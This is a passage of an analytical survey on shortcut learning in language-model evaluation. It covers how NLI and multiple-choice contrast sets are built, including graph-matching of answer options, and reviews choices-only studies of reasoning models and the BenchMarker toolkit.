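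Some shortcuts require both the premise and the hypothesis. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that in several NLI datasets, entailed hypotheses tend to use more common expressions than their premises. This is natural, since a specific word such as "sprint" entails a more general and more common one such as "run". Language models use this pattern, and training on NLI data makes them rely on it more. A model that relies on it has to use the premise, so it may score well on attentiveness without judging whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

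The default label results from drawing the new partner at random. Researchers can avoid it by pairing existing questions that have matching answer options, since each question then keeps its own gold answer.

### How far the two studies disagree

Elazar and colleagues summarise Srikanth and Rudinger's study as finding no reliance on the hypothesis, and their own as finding that reliance depends on the data and the model. The results are closer than these summaries suggest. Both studies tested RoBERTa-base, and Srikanth and Rudinger's table has two cells that resemble the attentiveness test, in which an entailment or a contradiction becomes neutral. RoBERTa got 77% of those items right, and its attentiveness on MNLI in Elazar and colleagues' study was 73.4%. Srikanth and Rudinger emphasised the roughly three quarters of items on which the model responded to the new premise, while Elazar and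 colleagues emphasised the rest.

The near match is partly a coincidence, because the tests differ in several ways:

- **Dataset.** The hand-edited items come from SNLI and δ-NLI. The random pairs come from ten other datasets, and on most of these RoBERTa-base was over 97% attentive.
- **Choice of items.** Srikanth and Rudinger picked items that simple models could solve, so artefacts were more likely to mislead the model. Elazar and colleagues used every item that the model hadn't labelled with the default.
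- **Size of the edit.** A hand-edited premise usually stays on the same subject, and the model has to notice what changed. A random premise changes everything, which should be easier to notice but is also less like the training data.
- **Training.** Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa for two passes through the data. Elazar and colleagues used ten, because earlier work had found that longer training reduces reliance on word overlap.

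Neither study supports a general claim about whether models ignore the premise. The most direct comparison would run both tests on the same trained model and dataset. SNLI is unsuitable because its random pairs have unreliable labels, so somebody would have to edit MNLI premises by hand.

### Training on re-paired items

The program that makes the test items can also make training data. For every MNLI training pair labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", Elazar and colleagues added a copy with a random premise and the label "neutral", which enlarged the training set by about two thirds. With this added data, T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary items stayed at 89.3%.

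This should help somewhat, because each of these hypotheses now appears once with its original label and once as neutral, so a model that reads only the hypothesis can't get both right. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) makes a similar argument about images. Ordinary training data never contain mismatched images, so training penalises a model only slightly for ignoring the image, and more data of the same kind won't change this. Adding mismatched pairs would increase the penalty.

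But T5-large may have learned only to pass the test. The same procedure produced the extra training items and the test items, and the rule "answer neutral if the sentences have nothing in common" gives the right label for both. A model could learn this rule and still ignore the details of a premise that is on the same subject as the hypothesis. The unchanged accuracy on MNLI is consistent with this. The gains that Geva and colleagues got from generated edits likewise hardly carried over to hand-edited questions. The study doesn't test the retrained T5-large on hand-edited premises, so it doesn't show whether the gain carries over to them.

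Adding re-paired examples to GPT-3's prompt raised attentiveness from 66.2% to 76.7% but lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 66.4%. (The 66.2% comes from the paper's comparison of training methods. Its main results give 62.0% for the same number of examples.) To check whether the extra neutral examples alone were responsible, the researchers tried a prompt in which half of the examples were ordinary neutral pairs. Attentiveness was then 69.3% and accuracy 78.1%, so most of the gain in attentiveness and all of the loss in accuracy came from the random premises.

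A model has less opportunity to use this rule when the edited premise stays on the same subject. When Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small further on his original and edited pairs, its consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. He attributes the fall to forgetting. Another possible cause is that only about a sixth of these training items were neutral, compared with a third in SNLI. When he mixed in a fresh sample of ordinary items on each pass, consistency rose by the same amount and accuracy fell only to 88.4%. His test edits came from the same language model as his training edits, so this result also needs to be checked on edits from another source.

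### Similar tests of recent models

Recent tests of this kind mostly use images. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested vision-language models by asking about an object after replacing it with a different one in generated images, so the correct answer was always "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, still said "yes" 63% of the time. Three newer Qwen3-VL models did so between 27% and 35% of the time, and the largest had the highest rate. These are fairly small open models, and the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. As with random re-pairing, a model could get a perfect score by always giving the same answer, in this case "no".

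*It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) raises a more serious problem for any test that counts changed answers. It found that vision-language models reacted more to the presence of a picture than to its content. The study gave 13 models 200 sentences, each containing a phrase with a literal and a figurative meaning, and told them to label each sentence from the text alone. Adding a picture of the intended meaning changed 20.5% of their labels, and adding a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When a model gave different labels with the two pictures, the difference matched the meanings shown only 37% of the time.

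The same could happen with premises. A model might change its answer because a new premise is long or oddly worded, and this would still raise its attentiveness score. One control would be to replace the premise with a paraphrase, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. If the model changed its answer nearly as often with paraphrases as with random premises, a high attentiveness score would be little evidence that it reads the premise.

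## Multiple-choice pairs mined by graph matching

With random re-pairing, the correct answer is nearly always the same default. Multiple-choice datasets allow re-pairing without this weakness. If two existing questions can share the same two options and have opposite answers, each keeps its own gold answer and no default response is right for both.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a contrast set of such pairs from six published datasets. They wanted to know whether language models rank highly on multiple-choice leaderboards because of what they know or because they exploit patterns in the options. High choices-only accuracy can't settle this, for the same reason that a high hypothesis-only score can't in NLI. One of the pairs is:

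| Question | Options | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Some aerosols can decrease temperatures by blocking what? | the sun, rain | the sun |
| Which of the following increases moisture? | the sun, rain | rain |

A model that ignores the question gives the same answer both times, so it gets exactly one of the two right. As with the invented NLI pairs about dogs, its accuracy over many pairs is 50% and its consistency is zero, however strong the patterns in the options are. (This assumes that the options appear in the same order. If the order varied at random, a model that always chose the first option would get some pairs entirely right and others entirely wrong, but its accuracy would still average 50%.)

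Balepur and Rudinger chose not to write the pairs by hand because good distractors are difficult to write, even for experts, and rewritten questions may be easier or harder than the originals. They also wanted to avoid the biases that a language model might introduce if it wrote the pairs.

### The graph and the matching

The method treats the dataset as a graph, a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them:

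1. Each question becomes a vertex.
2. The program draws an edge between two questions if the gold answer of each means the same as a distractor of the other.
3. It selects as many edges as possible without using any question twice. Such a selection is a maximum matching.
4. For each selected edge, it makes a pair in which both questions keep their wording and the two gold answers become the options.

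To decide whether two options mean the same, the program converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers from a model trained on NLI data. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Balepur and Rudinger set the threshold at 0.85. Let question i have the options Cᵢ and the gold answer aᵢ. An edge between questions i and j then requires both of the following:

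- Cⱼ contains an option other than aⱼ whose similarity to aᵢ is at least 0.85.
- Cᵢ contains an option other than aᵢ whose similarity to aⱼ is at least 0.85.

An exact comparison of the words would be simpler, but it would miss matches such as "rain" and "rainfall".

Four invented questions show how this works.

| | Question | Gold answer | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which tool drives in a nail? | hammer | saw, ladder, paintbrush |
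| 2 | Which tool cuts a plank in two? | saw | hammer, spirit level, paintbrush |
| 3 | Which tool shows whether a shelf is horizontal? | spirit level | saw, measuring tape, paintbrush |
| 4 | Which tool shows how long a shelf is? | tape measure | spirit level, hammer, ladder |

"Hammer" is a distractor of question 2 and "saw" is a distractor of question 1, so an edge joins questions 1 and 2. An edge joins questions 2 and 3 for the same reason, with "saw" and "spirit level" as the matching options. Questions 3 and 4 also get an edge if the similarity between "tape measure" and "measuring tape" is at least 0.85. Although "hammer" is a distractor of question 4, questions 1 and 4 get no edge because question 1 has no option like "tape measure". The remaining pairs, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, have no match in either direction.

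The graph is therefore a chain, 1–2–3–4. A program that started by pairing questions 2 and 3 would leave 1 and 4 without partners, giving only one pair. The maximum matching gives two pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Questions 1 and 2 now both have the options "hammer" and "saw", and questions 3 and 4 both have "spirit level" and "tape measure".

Both options in a mined pair are gold answers from the original dataset, so any habit that distinguished the writers' correct answers from their distractors, such as making the correct ones longer, applies equally to both.

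### Why the match has to run both ways

If the program could combine any two questions, the wrong option would often be easy to rule out. For example, Balepur and Rudinger note that if one gold answer is a ratio and the other is a whole number, a question about a ratio has only one option of the right kind. Under the edge rule, each wrong option matches, or nearly matches, one that the original dataset offered for that question, so it should be about as plausible as the dataset's other distractors.

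The rule also means that both labels in the pair come from existing annotation, so neither a person nor a model has to judge them again. The dataset already counts "saw" as a wrong answer to question 1 and "hammer" as a wrong answer to question 2. Without the rule, an answer could be right for both questions. Suppose one question asks what falls from clouds in winter (gold answer "snow") and another asks what fills a water butt (gold answer "rain"). Rain also falls in winter, so the first question would have two correct options. Under the rule, mining would produce this pair only if the first question already listed "rain" as a distractor.

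Dataset writers do make such mistakes. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) cites a study of commonsense questions in which people rated a distractor the most plausible option more than 20% of the time. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and doing well. The gold answer is "accomplished", but people preferred "proud". If mining paired those two answers, a model could lose a point for a sensible choice. The rate of disputed labels in the mined set could be lower than 20%, because mining keeps only one distractor per question and it may not be the disputed one.

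Mistakes in the embeddings would be more damaging, because they would remove the reason to think that the wrong options are plausible and the labels correct. Phrases can have similar embeddings without meaning the same thing, and opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" are a familiar risk because people use them in similar sentences. If the program accepted "decrease" as a match for the distractor "increase", it could offer "decrease" as a wrong option for a question where "decrease" is correct. Balepur and Rudinger call their threshold strict but don't report how many of the matches were wrong.

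### The 820 mined questions

Balepur and Rudinger applied the method to 7,611 evaluation questions from UnifiedQA, a collection of datasets converted to a common format. They chose commonsense datasets because models had done especially well on such data when given only the answer options. The matching produced 410 pairs, or 820 questions.

| Dataset | Subject | Original questions | Mined questions | Share mined (%) |
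|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 1,221 | 377 | 30.9 |
| QASC | School science, combining facts | 926 | 285 | 30.8 |
| ARC | School science | 1,172 | 79 | 6.7 |
| OpenBookQA | Questions like those in open-book exams | 500 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Social IQa | Everyday social situations | 1,954 | 53 | 2.7 |
| Physical IQa (PIQA) | Everyday physical tasks | 1,838 | 4 | 0.2 |
| All | | 7,611 | 820 | 10.8 |

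Four of the six datasets contribute an odd number of questions, so at least two pairs must combine questions from different datasets. The researchers prepared a separate set of solved examples for each dataset, so the two prompts in a mixed pair differ in more than the question. This slightly weakens the guarantee that a model ignoring the question will get exactly one of the pair right.

To check quality, three doctoral students in computer science compared the mined distractors for 50 questions with random ones. Both versions had the same question and gold answer, and the random distractor was the gold answer to another question in the same dataset. All three students rated the mined distractors as significantly more plausible.

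This is good evidence that the edge rule works better than drawing answers at random, though that is a weak baseline. The students didn't compare the mined distractors with the original ones, so their ratings can't show whether less plausible distractors made the questions easier. High ratings also can't rule out labelling errors, because a "distractor" that was actually a correct answer would seem very plausible.

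### The ranking of 12 models

Balepur and Rudinger tested 12 models from six families: LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma and Yi. These were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each prompt therefore began with three, five or ten solved examples.

Many of the models beat random guessing on the original questions when they saw only the options. Models that ranked higher with the full question also tended to score higher without it. This could be because shortcuts produced the ranking or because stronger models were better at both tasks.

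The accuracies on the original and mined questions are not directly comparable, because the mined questions have only two options and a guess is more likely to be right. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of QASC's questions, which have eight options each, and guesses the rest. It would score 60% + 40%/8 = 65% on the originals and 60% + 40%/2 = 80% on two-option versions. A model could therefore lose the benefit of a shortcut on the mined set and still score higher there than on the originals.

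Balepur and Rudinger therefore compared the models' rankings. If one model relied on the options much more than the others, it should fall in the ranking when that stops working. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For 12 models there are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ways to pick two of them. If D of these pairs of models are in a different order on the two sets, and there are no ties, then

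τ = 1 − 2D/66.

The value is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 4 of 66 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 4 of 66 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3 of 66 |

(The last column follows from the formula and assumes no ties.)

Some reversals in rank would be likely even if no model relied on shortcuts. A model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 1.4 points on 820 questions, so two models a point apart could easily swap ranks by chance.

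Tau can also stay high when one model's rank changes a lot. If the top model fell to fifth place and the other 11 kept their order, only four pairs would be reversed and tau would still be 0.88. But Balepur and Rudinger state that no model's rank dropped markedly, which suggests that the few reversals involved models with neighbouring ranks.

They conclude that the models' ranks on UnifiedQA don't come mainly from their ability to use the options alone, and that none of the 12 models is a "choices-only cheater". They think multiple-choice tests may still rank models reliably by knowledge.

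### Shortcuts that leave the ranking unchanged

A stable ranking is what one would expect if no model used shortcuts. It is also what one would expect if all the models used them equally. Let s be the share of mined questions that a model answers by an options-only shortcut, and let k be its accuracy on the rest. The shortcut is right half the time, so

accuracy = s/2 + (1 − s)k.

Take three invented models, and suppose that all of them ignore the question 40% of the time. The table gives percentages.

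| Model | Accuracy when it uses the question (k) | Mined accuracy, s = 0 | Mined accuracy, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 74 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 62 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so tau is 1 even though each model ignores two questions in five. The shortcut lowers the scores and narrows the gaps between them, but the ranking doesn't reflect either effect.

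The test works better when models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut. Suppose model A uses it 40% of the time and model B only 10%. On the mined set, A scores 74% and B scores 5% + 72% = 77%. If the shortcut is right 70% of the time on the original questions, and k is the same there, A scores 82% and B scores 79%. A therefore falls from first to second on the mined set, which is the drop in rank that Balepur and Rudinger were looking for.

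Even unequal reliance can go unnoticed if the models differ enough in ability. The formula can be rearranged as

accuracy = 1/2 + (1 − s)(k − 1/2).

Suppose a strong model has k = 0.95, while a weaker one has k = 0.80 and never uses the shortcut. The strong model could ignore the question almost a third of the time and still rank higher, because (1 − s) × 0.45 is greater than 0.30 whenever s is below one third. Rank agreement is therefore a sensitive test only between models of similar ability.

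The results support the fairly narrow conclusion that none of the 12 models owed a much higher rank to unusually heavy use of the options. Rankings alone can't establish the abstract's broader claim that the models "do not exhibit reliance on choice-only shortcuts" when they have the question.

#### What accuracy and consistency would add

Absolute accuracy would limit how common the shortcut could be. Since k can't be more than 1, a model's accuracy on the mined set is at most 1 − s/2, and so

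s ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy).

A model with 95% accuracy could be using the shortcut on at most 10% of the questions. At 74% accuracy, the maximum is 52%, a limit too high to rule out much. Balepur and Rudinger plot the accuracies, but they base their argument only on the models' ranking.

The accuracies would be more informative alongside a control set containing the same 820 questions, each with its gold answer and one of its original distractors drawn at random. Guessing would be right half the time on both sets, but options-only shortcuts could raise scores only on the control. If a shortcut were right 70% of the time on the control and a model used it for 40% of the questions, the model would score 0.4 × (70 − 50) = 8 points higher there than on the mined pairs, provided that k was the same on both.

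Consistency would help to distinguish shortcut use from lack of knowledge. An accuracy of 74% could come from a model with s = 0.4 and k = 0.9, or from one that always uses the question and is right 74% of the time. If a model uses the shortcut for both questions in a pair or for neither, and its other mistakes are independent, it gets both right with probability (1 − s)k². The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model would get both, one or neither of the questions right.

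| Model | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on 40% of pairs, otherwise 90% accurate | 48.6 | 50.8 | 0.6 |
| No shortcut, 74% accurate | 54.8 | 38.5 | 6.8 |

In 410 pairs, the first model would get both questions wrong in about 2 and the second in about 28. In practice the comparison would be less clear, because differences in difficulty between questions can offset the effect of the shortcut, as with the IMDb reviews. Balepur and Rudinger report only accuracies and rankings, although they could have calculated consistency from the pairs and answers they already had.

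### Which questions survive mining

CommonsenseQA and QASC supplied 662 of the 820 mined questions (81%), although they make up 28% of the original set. Social IQa and PIQA make up half of the original set but 7% of the mined set. The ranking of models on the mined set therefore mostly reflects how well they handle everyday concepts and school science.

The number of options explains part of the imbalance. A QASC question has seven distractors that could match another question's gold answer, while a PIQA question has only one. The length of the options probably matters too. CommonsenseQA is based on ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, and the short name of a concept is more likely to recur in another question than one of PIQA's descriptions of how to do something.

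The mining also selects questions by the property the test is meant to study. A distractor stays in the mined set only if it closely resembles the gold answer to another question. Distractors whose style or content makes them look wrong will seldom resemble a gold answer, so the method tends to discard the questions whose options reveal most about the answer. If a model ignores the question mainly when the options contain a strong clue, it will do so less often on the mined questions than on the 6,791 that were left out. Good results on the mined pairs would then be weak evidence about the rest of the benchmark.

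Mining would probably produce few pairs from HellaSwag, where the test is most needed. Balepur and colleagues report that HellaSwag has the highest known choices-only accuracy. People wrote its correct answers and a language model wrote its distractors, so few distractors are likely to match a correct answer. High choices-only accuracy on HellaSwag and ARC led Balepur and Rudinger to choose commonsense data, but their six datasets don't include HellaSwag, and ARC contributed only 79 questions.

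Chance also has a small effect, because a graph can have several maximum matchings, and each would give a different test set. Repeating the evaluation on a few of them would show how much tau depends on the choice of matching.

Small datasets are another difficulty. The 7,611 questions form almost 29 million possible pairs, of which the final set uses 410. Halving the number of questions would leave about a quarter as many possible pairs, so a benchmark with a few hundred questions might produce hardly any matches.

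### The subset check and other replies

Balepur and Rudinger accept that having two options makes guessing easier, but argue that the plausibility ratings show the questions aren't too easy. They also tested the models on the same 820 questions with all the original options restored, using ten solved examples. The models' ranking on this subset agreed with their ranking on the full set about as closely as the ranking on the mined pairs did.

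Mining changes the mix of questions and cuts the options to two. The subset check separates these changes by restoring the original options while keeping the new mix of questions. The ranking stayed much the same, so neither change seems to have had much influence on it. That makes it less likely that a change in the mix of datasets cancelled out a real drop in one model's rank. However, the check also compares rankings, so it can't detect a shortcut that all the models share.

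Their other reply is about using a single collection. They chose data on which options-only accuracy was high, so they expect rankings to be at least as stable on benchmarks where it is lower, such as MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. This was reasonable for the models they tested, but options-only accuracy on MMLU can also be high. In *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2-72B answered 48.8% of MMLU questions correctly from the options alone, where guessing would get 25%.

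### Memorised answers

Mining leaves the text of each question and its gold answer unchanged, so a model trained on the questions and their answers can get both questions in a pair right from memory. This isn't an options-only shortcut, because the model needs the question to recall the answer, but the result would still overstate the model's knowledge. The edited maths problems don't have this weakness, because a remembered answer no longer works after the numbers change.

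Remembering which answer goes with a particular set of options is also less useful on mined pairs. Cao and colleagues found signs of this kind of memory when they tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. They kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same benchmark. When Qwen2-72B saw only the options and not the question, this replacement lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. If the model had merely preferred options that looked like correct answers, the replacement should have made less difference.

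They also trained LLaMA-2-7B on test data from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects they had left out. Training on test questions can therefore produce a large options-only advantage, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage in published models comes from such training.

Mining breaks up the original sets of options, so a model that has memorised a full set will often not recognise the two that remain. Even if it does, both questions have the same two options, so it can't answer both correctly without using the questions. However, a model that has memorised the questions with their answers can still get both right. Paraphrasing the questions would make exact recall harder, but someone would have to check the new wording, and mining was meant to avoid that work.

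A model can also pass by word association. "Moisture" is much more strongly associated with "rain" than with "the sun", so a model could answer the second question in the aerosol pair without working out what increases moisture. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is for. Knowing that rain and moisture go together is part of common sense, but a benchmark like QASC, meant to test whether a model can combine facts, should require more than that knowledge.

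### Later uses and alternatives

Published reuse of the matching method is hard to find. Balepur and colleagues (2025) recommend that benchmark makers supply a contrast set so that others can check for shortcuts. They cite the mined pairs as an example but leave further work on automatic construction to others, suggesting the grammar-based edits of Li and colleagues as a possible model. They also recommend having the same source write the correct answers and the distractors to prevent shortcuts.

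Some newer methods use the original questions and need no matching distractors. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes a score, Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, designed to isolate the question's effect on the model's answer. Such a score could in principle cover the questions that mining discards. It could also reveal a shortcut that every model uses, because it doesn't depend on comparing models. However, it requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial systems don't provide.

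*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, includes a version of the options-only test in which the model must also explain its choice and guess the question. The test can be applied to any multiple-choice item, but it has the usual limitation of a partial-input test.

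## Reasoning models that answer without seeing the question

A student who sees only the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum" might guess that the question asks for a renewable resource and choose "trees". This guess requires some knowledge of science. Researchers disagree about whether answering correctly in this way is a shortcut, and what a contrast set tests for depends partly on whether it is.

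### Three explanations for the success of 2023 models

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models from 2023 (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) only the answer options from multiple-choice questions in ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was significantly higher than the score for always giving the most frequent letter. The highest accuracy was LLaMA-2's 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline. These models are long out of date, but the explanations they tested for the models' accuracy still matter.

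They first tested for memorisation by giving the models the question with four copies of the correct answer, four blank options, or no options, and asking for the letter. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, by a small margin. But these prompts use the question to trigger the memory, while a model in the choices-only test sees only the options. Cao and colleagues' later test with replaced wrong options suggests that some models do remember sets of options.

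The second explanation was that some options look correct by themselves. To test this, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was true or false. They converted the replies into a score that can be compared with ordinary accuracy:

- 1/k if the model marked k options true and the gold answer was one of them
- 0 if it marked only wrong options true
- 1/4 if it marked none true, which is the same as guessing

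On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they were given all four together. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the models also compare options, for instance by looking for the odd one out. But the scoring may exaggerate the difference, because a model that marks all four options true gets only 1/4, even if it is most confident in the gold answer. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.

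The third explanation was that models work out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to choices-only accuracy, and replacing the model's question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases. They also read 50 of LLaMA-2's successes on ARC and 50 of its failures. In 43 of the successes, one of the options answered the model's question, and about 18 of those 43 questions (42%) meant the same as the original, compared with none of the questions in the failures.

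Guessing the question can't fully explain the successes, because in most of them the guessed question differed from the original. The two methods also succeeded on partly different items, with an average kappa of 0.32.

### Adding written reasoning

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) ran a similar test on 12 newer models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA (a set of graduate-level questions). Each model answered both directly and after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset when the question was present (the paper's introduction gives 27), and in 15 when it was absent.

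The highest choices-only score mentioned in the text is GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC, where guessing would score about 25%. The table gives the percent choices-only accuracy for five of the other models.

| Model | ARC, direct | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
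| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

GPT-5 Mini gained more than 6 points on both datasets, but most other changes were small. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its accuracy only slightly. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the models may solve these items in much the same way whether or not they write out their reasoning. If so, the written reasoning, called a trace, could show how they do it.

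### Sorting the traces by strategy

One of the researchers read 180 choices-only traces from ARC, with equal numbers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. Some traces led to correct answers and some to wrong ones. The researcher grouped them by strategy, and a trace could contain more than one. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement.

| Strategy | Example from a trace |
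|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Naming patterns in the options | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | The question must be about how to get reliable results |
| Shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

Balepur and colleagues regard only the last strategy as a clear problem, because the others use skills the questions are meant to test, or more advanced ones. On ARC, the odds of a correct answer were about half as high when the trace used a shallow cue, but on MMLU shallow cues made no significant difference.

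The researchers also compared the questions the models guessed with the real ones. When a model chose the right option, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, its guess matched only 9% and 13% of the time. The 83% is about twice LLaMA-2's 42%, but LLaMA-2 had to write a question for every item, while the newer models wrote one only when they chose to.

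These figures fit the idea that models recover the question and then answer it, but they would also fit a model that picks an option first and then makes up a question to suit it. In one trace, the model considered two questions, "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and a question about which option is a metal. If it had already picked "trees" for some other reason, it would naturally have written the first question, which matches the original, whereas if it had picked "aluminum", it would probably have written the second. Correct picks would therefore come with matching questions even if the guessed question played no part in the choice.

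Shallow cues are also hard to distinguish from patterns. In one ARC item, the question is what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options are a car engine (the gold answer), a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues call this shallow, but in the trace about trees, the model also looked for the odd one out before it arrived at a question.

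They repaired the item by replacing the car engine with a gas stove, so that all four options belonged in a kitchen. Gemini then incorrectly picked the glass bottle as the outlier. The repair removed the artefact but not Gemini's strategy of choosing the odd one out. This is one example, and nobody has shown how often such a repair would work.

### How far to trust a trace

A trace may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues applied three checks, and the traces passed them all:

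- **Do models keep their answers when they reason?** They did so far more often than chance would predict, so reasoning did not completely change their choices. A model could still reach the same answer in a different way.
- **Does the trace support the answer?** GPT-5 read the traces from the three models and predicted the chosen option more than 90% of the time. It would also be able to do this if the traces were justifications written to fit a choice the model had already made.
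- **Do models mention an obvious change to the options?** The researchers altered 42 ARC questions, for example by duplicating the correct option or replacing one option with "banana". The models always mentioned the change or switched their answer. Such changes are hard to miss, so the check says little about subtle cues such as the length or style of an option.

None of the checks tests whether the strategy in the trace caused the model's choice. Balepur and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee that it did, and treat the traces as "soft evidence". The prompt may also have influenced what the models wrote, since it told them the question was missing and that they should use "any strategy necessary".

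Another possibility is that the models remembered the test questions. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen them in training. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but a model could remember a question and paraphrase it. *BenchMarker* estimates that 38% of the ARC questions and 45% of the MMLU questions it sampled are available online. Breaking down the 83% match rate by whether the question is online would help to separate memory from inference.

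### The case against the format

Nikhil Chandak and colleagues take a harsher view of choices-only success in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). Balepur and colleagues cite their paper for the view that models succeed by exploiting shallow cues in the options, and that they also exploit these cues when they have the question. In answer matching, the title's alternative to multiple choice, the model writes its own answer and another model compares it with the gold answer.

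The traces are evidence against the claim that all the cues are shallow, but there is still a reason to prefer written answers. A model that eliminates three false options has used real knowledge, but it might not have produced the fourth without seeing it. If a benchmark is meant to test whether a model can produce an answer, both skilful and shallow uses of the options inflate the score. Written answers prevent both, although errors by the model that matches them to the reference answers add noise.

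Balepur and colleagues would keep the multiple-choice format and use traces to find items that need repair. This is reasonable if the aim is to test knowledge as a school exam does. The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of the tests, which more evidence about traces would not settle.

### Two ways of counting in BenchMarker

BenchMarker automatically checks whether models that answer correctly without seeing the question have worked out what it was. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each see only the options, reason step by step, choose one, and guess the question. A language model then judges whether the guess matches the real question. BenchMarker treats a correct choice with a mismatched guess as a sign of a shortcut, and flags items by a majority vote of the three models.

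In one example, the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates and motor oil. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. BenchMarker would flag the item only in the first case.

The toolkit's developers checked the judge against human annotators on 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always answering "not flawed". However, the annotators decided only whether the two questions matched, so their labels can't confirm that a model with a mismatched question had used a shortcut.

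The audit covered up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 datasets. The table shows how many questions the models solved without seeing them and how many BenchMarker flagged.

| Dataset | Solved without the question (%) | Flagged as having a shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 55 | 6 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 |
| SuperGPQA | 27 | 10 |
| HellaSwag | 84 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 |
| All 12 datasets | 49 | 12 |

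BenchMarker concludes that choices-only accuracy exaggerates how common shortcuts are. This is probably true, but the lower figures aren't reliable estimates either, because the method can overcount or undercount shortcuts.

It can flag lucky guesses. If three models guessed at random and independently among four options, at least two would be right on

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64,

or about 16% of the items, and their guessed questions would rarely match. Luck alone could therefore account for the 6% on ARC and the 9% on MMLU.

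BenchMarker can also miss shortcuts, because a model may guess the question correctly and still choose its answer by a surface cue. Suppose the options are "Bats are blind", "Bats see only at night" and "Bats are not blind". A model can easily guess that the question is about bats' eyesight, however it chooses its answer. A model that prefers answers containing "not" would be right, and BenchMarker would not flag the item. This matters for TruthfulQA, because Namjoo and colleagues found that negation helped to predict the correct answer in the two-option version. The fall from 83% to 6% on that dataset may therefore reflect how easy the questions are to guess more than how the models chose.

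The two ways of counting also lead to different conclusions about evaluation. The developers ran ten models on the ordinary questions and compared their average accuracy across groups of items. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Solved without the question | Not solved without it | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 89.9 | 85.3 | 85 | 88 |
| MMLU | 82.3 | 76.5 | 76 | 80 |
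| SuperGPQA | 55.8 | 45.0 | 53 | 47 |
| HellaSwag | 81.0 | 63.0 | 74 | 79 |
| TruthfulQA | 82.9 | 49.9 | 60 | 78 |
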